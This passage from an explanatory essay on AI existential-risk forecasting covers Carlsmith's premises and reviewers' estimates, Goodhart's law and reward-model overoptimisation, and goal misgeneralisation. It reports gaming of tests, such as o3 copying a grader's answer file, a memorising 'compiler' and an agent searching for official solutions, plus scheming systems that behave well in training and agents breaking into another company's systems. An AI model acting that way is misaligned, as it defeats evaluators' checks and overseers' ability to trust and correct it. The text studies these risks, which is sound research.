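A gap in intelligence doesn't always give the smarter species control over the other. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) considers the argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer. He notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never had such control over them. Human power also owes a lot to culture and technology, and a single uneducated person would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. More importantly,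 chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build. Carlsmith still thinks some worry is reasonable, because people's control over that process may not be enough.

Blake, one of the skeptics, asked who in their right mind would try to hunt down every last cockroach. That is a fair reply to stories about an AI system that sets out to exterminate people, but it doesn't help much if the system destroys their habitat while doing something else. It is harder to dismiss the more general point that most species have survived the arrival of humans. Comparisons with past cases do sometimes change people's minds. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the study after learning more about how often species went extinct once humans appeared.

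### Steps to disaster and steps to safety

Three skeptics said they disagreed with the concerned group mainly because a long list of things has to go wrong before AI can wipe out humanity. For example, someone has to build a superintelligent system, it has to have dangerous goals, and people have to miss the warning signs. If there are six such steps and each has a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all six happen is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. At 90% each, it is 53%, about eleven times as high. Few people could produce good evidence for choosing 90% over 60% for a step such as "governments react too late".

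Some of the concerned participants made the same argument in reverse: humanity will survive only if people learn to control very capable systems, every leading developer uses the method, and the method keeps working as the systems improve. If survival takes six steps, each with a 60% chance of success, humanity has a 4.7% chance of surviving. Teshi, a concerned participant, called these two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

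Logic alone doesn't favour either style. If catastrophe requires several things all to happen, survival requires only that one of them doesn't. But survival may also require several things, in which case any one failure is enough for catastrophe. Real risks usually mix the two. Suppose companies deploy 100 powerful systems and each has a 2% chance of escaping control. If the systems fail independently, the chance of at least one escape is 87%. If they are so alike that either all of them escape or none do, it is 2%. A forecaster who treats "a system escapes" as a single step may overlook a hundred separate chances for it to happen.

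Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, objects to multiplying the probabilities of many stages to get a small number, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had divided the path to the nomination into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance at each.

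People find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages have already happened and work out what they would have learned from them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is much stronger than he looks, in which case he has a 90% chance of surviving each of six stages. Otherwise his chance at each stage is 40%. Before the race begins, his chance at any particular stage is 50%. But his chance of getting through all six is 11%, seven times the 1.6% that comes from multiplying six 50% chances together. Someone who has watched him survive five stages should give him an 87% chance at the sixth.

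Carlsmith lists two further problems with multiplying. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the result. The outcome might also come about by a route that isn't on the list. He replies that cruder methods have biases too, because someone who estimates the chance of catastrophe in one go can easily overlook how much has to happen first. In the election example, multiplication gives exactly the right answer if the probability for each stage assumes that the candidate passed the earlier ones. Those probabilities are hard to estimate, but a forecaster who skips the multiplication still has to account for them somehow.

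### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who was working at Open Philanthropy, divided the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. **Timelines (65%).** It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people.
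2. **Incentives (80%).** There are strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. **Disempowerment (40%).** The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
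6. **Catastrophe (95%).** This loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% partly because he expected developers to test for the problem and to have commercial and legal reasons not to release a system that might act against its users. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humans losing power.

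By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A modest increase in each of the first five figures, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, is enough to double the product. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

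To check whether the framing affected his estimate, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, and again as a list of ways humanity might turn out to be fine. The answers were consistent with his original 5%, but he admitted that this didn't prove much, because he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also treated his estimate as a lower bound, since power-seeking AI might cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises were false.

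In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith had built the steps around avoiding catastrophe. Lifland wanted to ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and he thought Carlsmith's framing might systematically lead readers to underestimate the risk. The difference matters because a world that reaches the 2070 deadline without losing control of AI is not necessarily safe.

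Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book with Yudkowsky on the danger of superintelligent AI, likewise thought that survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. His review used three premises, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and put the risk above 77%. The number of steps explains very little of the gap between him and Carlsmith, whose three-premise version has nearly the same structure but uses probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. They disagree about how hard the problem is and how well people will respond.

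### Which premises carry the disagreement

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review Carlsmith's draft and give their own probabilities. The reviewers included the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad; Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance; Neel Nanda; and Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who have both worked at OpenAI. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, and Carlsmith described their May 2023 answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

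| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
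| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

People with similar overall estimates often reached them for different reasons. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner both expected powerful AI to take longer than Carlsmith did. But Garfinkel also thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power, while Aschenbrenner expected people to correct failures fairly easily. He suspected that the values of any system they failed to correct would be only slightly off, or even better than human values. An argument that changed Garfinkel's mind about alignment might therefore barely change Aschenbrenner's estimate. Thorstad's overall estimate,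 about one in five million, comes mostly from near-zero probabilities for alignment difficulty and disempowerment.

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three premises, although they are commonly pictured as doubting that powerful AI is coming or that it will be hard to control. Multiplying their probabilities for the first four premises gives a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below Carlsmith's 14%. Almost all of the disagreement is about whether a failure on that scale would end in existential catastrophe. The implied chance that it would is 38% for Carlsmith and 2% for the superforecasters.

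Some of that difference is about ethics rather than forecasting. Carlsmith considers the sixth premise largely an ethical matter, because it asks how bad it would be for humans to lose power permanently to machines, and he saw less reason to defer to superforecasters on it. If they had accepted his 95%, the product of their figures would have risen from about 0.2% to 0.5%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the estimates for disempowerment.

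The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is also five times the product of their six median figures. The gap may reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, but the medians come from different people, and their product needn't equal the median of the individual forecasters' products. Kokotajlo's answers avoid this problem because they come from one person. His six figures multiply to 44%, yet he put the overall risk at 65%, and he said he was worried about the fallacy.

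Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' lower estimates, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much and he had already allowed for thoughtful people giving lower numbers. He accepted that he had to move at least a little, since higher estimates from them would have made him more confident in his own view, and so lower ones had to make him less confident.

### What "default" assumes

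Under either default-success or default-failure, one outcome needs no special explanation. If the argument for catastrophe is inconclusive, someone who starts from success concludes that people will probably be fine. Someone who starts from failure and finds the case for safety inconclusive draws the opposite conclusion. Each can feel that the other side has failed to prove its point.

Forecasters can also disagree about which efforts are exceptional and which are part of the default outcome. Companies ordinarily fix a product that injures customers, if only to avoid lawsuits, so a skeptic may count the testing, regulation and recalls that would follow an AI accident as part of the default. A concerned forecaster may think that controlling a system smarter than its makers would take far more than companies ordinarily do, and so leave that extra effort out of the default.

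Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. That rule isn't evidence about how likely the defendant is to be guilty. People who ask for a "conservative" view of AI similarly confuse how bad a mistake would be with how likely an outcome is. In 2001 Yudkowsky gave the example of a toll bridge, where a conservative estimate of revenue assumes half the expected traffic and a conservative estimate of the load assumes ten times the expected traffic. Someone can believe that catastrophe is unlikely and still want developers to prove that their systems are safe.

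People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe may therefore agree about what to do. One skeptic in the 2023 study saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, because both were far too high. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) supports this attitude by calculating that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

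### How much a long argument is worth

The skeptics' doubts about theory go beyond AI. Blake thought that theories usually fail against reality unless they are well grounded in mathematics or something similar. Stella, a concerned participant, gave one of the clearest statements of the skeptical case, which is that many arguments for existential risk run through several steps without direct evidence and use vague concepts such as "intelligence", and that arguments of this type are often wrong. This treats the argument itself as a member of a reference class. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt. He has a background sense that visions of the future like his are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered.

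Someone who rejects an argument still has their prior, though, and the prior isn't zero. Suppose a seven-step argument would justify a 50% chance of catastrophe if it were sound, and that anyone who rejects it falls back on 0.1%. Someone who thinks each step is 90% likely to hold gives the whole argument a 48% chance of being sound and ends up at 24%. Someone who gives each step 50% gives the whole argument less than a 1% chance and ends up at 0.5%. Their estimates differ by a factor of nearly 50, even though they agree about what the argument would show if it were sound.

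Theories have sometimes come years before anyone could demonstrate them. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. But he could tell experimenters what to test for, an element that gives off more neutrons than it absorbs. Arguments about AI catastrophe have had fewer such checks. Gowers describes these debates as layers of objections, replies and replies to those replies, and admits that until recently his own objections all came from the first layer. Anyone who dismisses the risk should know the standard replies. A skeptic could add that an argument can survive many rounds of debate without being tested.

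*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) partly answers that complaint by restating Carlsmith's premises as claims for which researchers can look for evidence. For example, it makes explicit the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems, and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test this on existing models, but they can't run an experiment on permanent human disempowerment, the premise on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most.

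Real incidents have the same limitation. Gowers mentions disturbing aspects of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems during an evaluation. Many skeptics in the 2023 study had said real-world demonstrations would sway them more than theory, and the incident is at least evidence that AI systems can do serious harm their developers didn't intend. But the superforecasters already gave a 10% chance to a trillion-dollar failure. They could raise that figure considerably and still think people would regain control 19 times out of 20.

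## Goodhart's law: do good results under weak optimisation continue under strong optimisation?

Blake, the skeptic who distrusted theories without mathematics behind them, might have more time for an argument based on Goodhart's law, because theorems and experiments support some of its steps. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises it hard. A school that judges its teachers by test scores may get a lot of lessons in taking tests, and eventually some altered answer sheets. The argument for AI catastrophe applies this to machines:

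1. Developers can't measure everything they want from an AI system, so they optimise a proxy, which is something measurable that usually goes along with it.
2. The proxy differs from what they want.
3. The harder they optimise, the more the system's behaviour exploits the differences.
4. In a sufficiently capable system, the differences lead to catastrophe.

Most people who have trained a language model would agree that developers rely on imperfect proxies. The dispute is mostly about what happens as optimisation gets stronger. In a Goodhart-style disagreement, two forecasters accept that moderate optimisation has worked well so far, but only one expects much stronger optimisation to undo the good results.

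### How good the proxies are

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly. For a system that writes software, the proxy is often a set of automatic tests. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

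Reward models often score flawed answers above sound ones. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs containing a sound answer and an answer that exploits a known weakness in such models. The models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. When the exploit was to remove hedges, one model scored the sound answer higher in only 21% of pairs. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit.

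A perfect reward model would still only predict people's judgments, which can be wrong. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Anyone who selects for a high score also selects for the error in the score, so the winners turn out less good than they looked. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected share of the apparent gain that is real equals

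Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

If the goal and the measurement error have equal variances, half of the gain in the measure is a real gain in the goal. Any inexact measure will overstate the gain, but someone who knows the variances can correct for this, and stronger selection still produces more of the goal.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches conditions where the earlier relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, among ordinary answers, longer ones may usually be better. A reward model that learns this from ordinary answers will keep rewarding length even when extra words no longer help.

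Causal Goodhart happens when acting on the measure changes how it relates to the goal. Wind speed is a good guide to where a windmill will generate power, but enough windmills in one place slow the wind. If a teacher just changes the grades, they no longer reflect learning at all.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. According to a story that may not be true, the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it.

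A forecaster's answer depends heavily on which mechanism they have in mind. Those thinking of regressional error will expect stronger optimisation to bring disappointing gains, while those thinking of an adversary will expect good results until the adversary is clever enough to find the loophole. Years of good results before that point therefore won't reassure the second group much.

### When the error has a heavy tail

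Even simple random error, if it is occasionally enormous, can make stronger selection useless rather than just less effective than expected. Suppose a university admits the applicants with the highest exam scores, and a score is ability plus luck. If luck never changes a score by much, the top scorers are both able and lucky, and a higher cutoff brings in abler students. But if one applicant in a thousand has stolen the answers, nearly all the very top scorers are applicants of average ability who cheated, and raising the cutoff further achieves nothing.

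*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the answer can depend on how the proxy's error is distributed. It writes the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and models stronger optimisation as keeping only outcomes where U exceeds a rising threshold. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise. If the error is independent of V and its tail is light enough, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided V has no upper bound. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of V, the expected true value eventually falls back to what it was with no selection.

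For example, suppose a proxy score of 10 is the sum of a true value and an error, and the true value follows the standard normal distribution. If the error follows it too, a contribution of 5 from each is about 70 billion times as likely as 10 from one and 0 from the other, so a high score is evidence of a high true value. If the error instead exceeds x with probability 1/x³, the probability of an error of 10 or more is one in 1,000, while the probability of a true value of 10 or more is below one in 10²³. Nearly every outcome with a high score then has a large error and an ordinary true value.

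"Catastrophic" here means that optimising the proxy ends up no better than not optimising, which is much less severe than human extinction. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a somewhat worse result for the same kind of model. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the highest-scoring outcomes a higher score goes with a lower true value.

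Developers know that reward models are unreliable far from the data they were trained on, so they commonly penalise a system for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where Q(x) is the original model's probability of producing output x and P(x) is the trained model's. With heavy-tailed error, the penalty may not help. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then earn an average reward as high as you like with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. In the 1/x³ example, a model could behave exactly as before except once in 100,000 times, when it produces an output with an error above a million. That adds at least 10 to its average reward. Its KL divergence is about 0.0003, less than a six-hundredth of what it would be if the model just wrote two answers and kept the one with the higher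 score.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models seemed light-tailed, though they could examine only a tiny fraction of the possible outputs. The independence assumption is more doubtful. For example, a proxy might be accurate for very good and very bad answers and make large errors only on mediocre ones. Even if those errors were light-tailed and averaged zero at every level of quality, the highest scores would still go to mediocre answers.

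Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but sometimes the true value has one too. A trading system with capped rewards would get the same penalty for losing a million dollars as for losing a billion.

### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy with no random error can also go wrong if it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Because resources are limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The last two are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise the first two.

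Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. The system's proxy is revenue plus engagement, so it moves resources into those two. Utility rises to 20 when all four reach 5, but the system keeps moving resources until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start, although the proxy has risen throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

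Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions something like this happens whichever attributes the designers leave out, and that utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name. The conditions are fairly demanding:

- More of every attribute is better, and resources are limited, so that more of one eventually means less of another.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
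- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do the damage. (In the website example the loss stops at 14.1 because nothing can go below zero.)
- The system keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

Real systems may not meet these conditions. A program that writes better software doesn't obviously use up anybody's health or freedom. Concerned forecasters reply that today's systems are too weak to compete with people for much, and that a system running much of the economy would draw on the same land, energy and attention as everyone else.

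The theorem also assumes that the designers never change the proxy, but in practice they change it often. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that these changes can prevent a loss. If the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and the system wastes nothing, then small gains on the proxy are real gains, and the designers can keep choosing a new proxy as conditions change. This guarantee holds only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often people can intervene, and doesn't stop them from intervening. If the system can waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

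The earlier disagreement about whether change will be slow therefore also matters here. Forecasters who expect new technology to spread over decades have good reason to think people will update the proxy in time, but those who expect AI to compress decades of research into a year or two do not.

### Two forecasters and one curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how a proxy fails as optimisation gets stronger. The researchers, at OpenAI, needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used the labels to train smaller reward models as proxies, optimised a language model against those proxies, and measured how the gold model's scores for its answers changed.

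One of their methods was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most. This gives an exact measure of how strong the optimisation is, since the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score fitted

R = d(a − bd)

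Here a is the initial rate of improvement, and b determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that rate. The peak comes at d = a/2b. The formula was chosen using data with n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b.

Now take two forecasters who agree that a = 1. One thinks b is 0.05 and the other thinks it is 0.01.

| Optimisation (d) | True score if b = 0.05 | True score if b = 0.01 |
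|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5 (peak) | 9 |
| 20 | 0 | 16 |
| 50 | −75 | 25 (peak) |

At d = 1, equivalent to picking the best of about six answers, the two forecasters' predictions differ by 4%, which a little measurement noise would hide. Both forecasts can fit the early data, and both forecasters can truthfully say that optimisation has worked well so far. If the first forecaster is right but the developers believe the second, they will continue optimising to d = 50 and get far worse results than they started with.

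The best-of-n experiments stopped at about d = 3.2, where the two predictions are 13% apart. A careful experimenter could therefore tell which forecaster was right long before either peak, as long as both forecasters accept the formula, which they may not. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that a different formula, R = d(a − b log d), fitted better. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero, so b has no effect on R. But with a = 1, halving b from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from about d = 2.7 to about d = 20. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also works for methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating, because their models couldn't deliberately manipulate the proxy and the curves might not hold for models that can.

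*Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that trouble comes from optimising too hard. Developers can therefore avoid going past the peak by stopping early, if they can see where the peak is. Gao and colleagues could see it because they had the gold model. Real developers have to rely on samples of human judgment or held-out tests, which work for a news summary but are much harder to use for a research programme that no person can check.

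Retraining the proxy on fresh feedback during optimisation also helps. Doing so k times adds b·d·log k to the reinforcement-learning formula. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 20, ten rounds would raise the true score from 5 to about 16.5. This assumes a and b stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

More data should also delay the peak, but the amount needed may be very large. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which used a much larger gold model (70 billion parameters), found that performance grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. If data is the limit, doubling the performance reached with 10,000 comparisons would take about 10¹⁶ comparisons.

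### Does reward hacking grow with capability?

The argument for doom depends on stronger systems exploiting their proxies more. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) tries to explain why hacking gets worse as models get smarter. It argues that a reward reduces many human values to one number, so good and bad behaviour can get the same score, and training then pushes the model towards whichever is easier.

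Recent measurements only partly support the claim that results get worse under stronger optimisation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step computing tasks in which shortcuts were available. Asked to search a large log file for certain entries, OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers intended for the grader and copied them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never took a shortcut on the standard tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9% of runs. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's original training but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards, did so in 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning makes models take more shortcuts, but the two models also differ in other parts of their later training.

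Ability alone doesn't explain how often the models cheated. o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 both succeeded on about 88% of tasks, and o3 cheated in 11.8% of runs. All 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, including the two Claude models, at 1.8% and 1.2%. Those two increases are too small to mean much on their own, but a rise in all 13 models is unlikely to be due to chance. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so we can infer little from it about the strongest systems of 2026.

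On a fixed set of tasks, bigger or better models mostly hack less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, under the better of two reward designs, the hacking rate was 25.5% for a model with 2 billion parameters and 11.9% for one with 32 billion. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that more capable Anthropic reasoning models tended to hack less, but it found no significant trend over time. It adds that hacking may have moved to harder tasks, which would fit what Thaman saw. If so, the future rate depends on how quickly models improve relative to how quickly people give them harder work, and a benchmark with fixed tasks measures only the effect of better models.

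The length of the task seems to matter too. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build programs ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set that combined those features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the two pass rates was smaller for stronger models, but its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, and giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably close it. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. Some of it was blatant reward hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that just memorised the test inputs, but an honest programmer can also write features that fail in combination.

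Training can make hacking appear very quickly. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), some small models went from almost no hacking to rates of 80–90% within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Llama 3.1-8B stayed close to zero even after its trainers had shown it examples of hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that improved over successive versions, selected only by their grades. Hacking declined on 38 test cases from outside the selection process, even though selecting only by grades would be expected to favour cheats. The researchers couldn't tell which change to the agents caused the decline.

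*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against averaging these results into one trend, because the studies define and count hacking differently, and it draws no conclusion about a general effect of scale. Even within a single study of 21 games, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), how much a model hacked in one setting didn't predict how much it hacked in another.

Skeptics can accept most of these numbers and still point out that people noticed the hacking. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that, during training, its developers saw the agent searching a project's history for the official solution. Once people notice a loophole, they can often close it. Thaman cut the average rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% by restricting access to files and tightening the checks, with almost no loss of successful runs. This is probably the skeptics' best evidence on this question. However, it applies only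 to hacks that people can recognise, and Thaman expects such measures to help less as models find subtler ones. Reading a model's written reasoning also misses some hacks, since 28% of the exploits came with no stated rationale.

### From a bad score to a catastrophe

The harms in these experiments are small, such as a fake test result or a padded answer. To argue from these to human extinction, one must also assume that the system can affect the whole world and that people can't correct it in time. Many people who argue that catastrophe is likely would add that the system actively pursues a high score. Whether training produces goals of that kind is a separate question.

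*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that, however closely a proxy is required to match human values, some proxy that meets the requirement is catastrophic when optimised. The result shows only that such proxies exist. The one in the proof is unnatural and was built for the purpose. According to the paper, the most natural proxies would probably be well aligned if the required match is strong.

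A more ordinary mistake, rewarding a means as if it were an end, can also lead to bad results. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for a stepping stone towards the goal. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and that the agent must then wait about 1,000 steps before it can get there again, so it averages about 0.1 per step. If the proxy gives 5 per step for standing on the stepping stone, the agent gets about 50 times more reward by staying there forever. People make this mistake with money, and a designer could plausibly make it with user approval or market share. The agent in this example ends up useless, but that doesn't make it dangerous.

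Such a failure would become dangerous if the system sought, as a means to its goal, something people need for themselves, such as control over computers, energy or the reward signal itself. The superforecasters who went through Carlsmith's premises mainly doubted that a failure would grow that far, so they could accept most of the argument from Goodhart's law and still expect people to shut the system down in time.

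## Whether good behaviour in training carries over to new situations

People can shut down a misbehaving AI system more easily if the system isn't trying to stop them. But developers can't directly see what a system is trying to do. They can only watch how it behaves in training and then estimate its generalisation, which means how it will behave in situations unlike those it was trained on. People who expect this to go badly usually rely on four premises:

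1. Training works on behaviour. It changes a system until its outputs score well, whatever goals lie behind those outputs.
2. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training.
3. Most of those goals come apart from the intended one when the system gets options it didn't have in training.
4. In a very capable system, people can't correct the problem once it appears.

The first premise is close to a plain description of how training works, so people mostly argue about the other three.

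### An agent that ran past the coin

A small video game experiment showed that a system can do well in training and still learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, apparently because they had learned to go right.

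Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which an agent in a new situation just flounders. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a sequence of actions τ: that it came from an agent pursuing some reward, or that it came from a device that isn't optimising anything. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and, on average,

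p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

In other words, its behaviour looks more like the successful pursuit of something else than like a malfunction.

An agent that heads right will often hit a coin by accident, so its raw score can be misleading. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the researchers thought the small difference might arise only because the first agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

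### Why more of the same data doesn't help

While the coin stays at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go right" predict the same behaviour. For every training level, the likelihood ratio is

P(behaviour | get the coin) / P(behaviour | go right) = 1

Multiplying the prior odds by 1, even 100,000 times, leaves them unchanged. Someone who began by thinking "get the coin" nine times as likely as "go right" will still think so after watching all the training, and someone who began with the opposite odds will keep those. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one hypothesis equally well.

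Moving the coin quickly shows whether the agent learned to pursue it or just to go right. Suppose an agent that pursues the coin gets it in 95% of levels, while one that goes right hits it by accident in 55%. If the agent gets the coin in 59 levels out of 100, the evidence favours "go right" by a factor of about 10²⁵. Levels in which both goals lead to the same actions can't distinguish between them, however many are run.

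Developers of large AI systems can't always create the right test. They may not have thought of the unintended goal, or the test may be too dangerous to run, such as giving a system a real chance to take over a company's computers. A sufficiently capable system might also scheme, meaning that it behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, accepts that a very wide range of motivations could produce good behaviour for this reason. If a schemer can recognise every test, its behaviour on those tests gives no evidence that it is scheming.

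Developers who can create the right training situations may not need many of them. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and their agent then went for the coin wherever it was.

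Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. Spreading the cheese over a wider area in training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

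The 2% of levels is fair evidence for optimism, since a small amount of the right data fixed the problem. But the researchers knew which mistake to correct because they had designed the test that exposed it, and the mistake did no harm. How reassuring this is about AI catastrophe depends on whether developers will see a powerful system's mistakes before they do serious harm.

### Counting the possible goals

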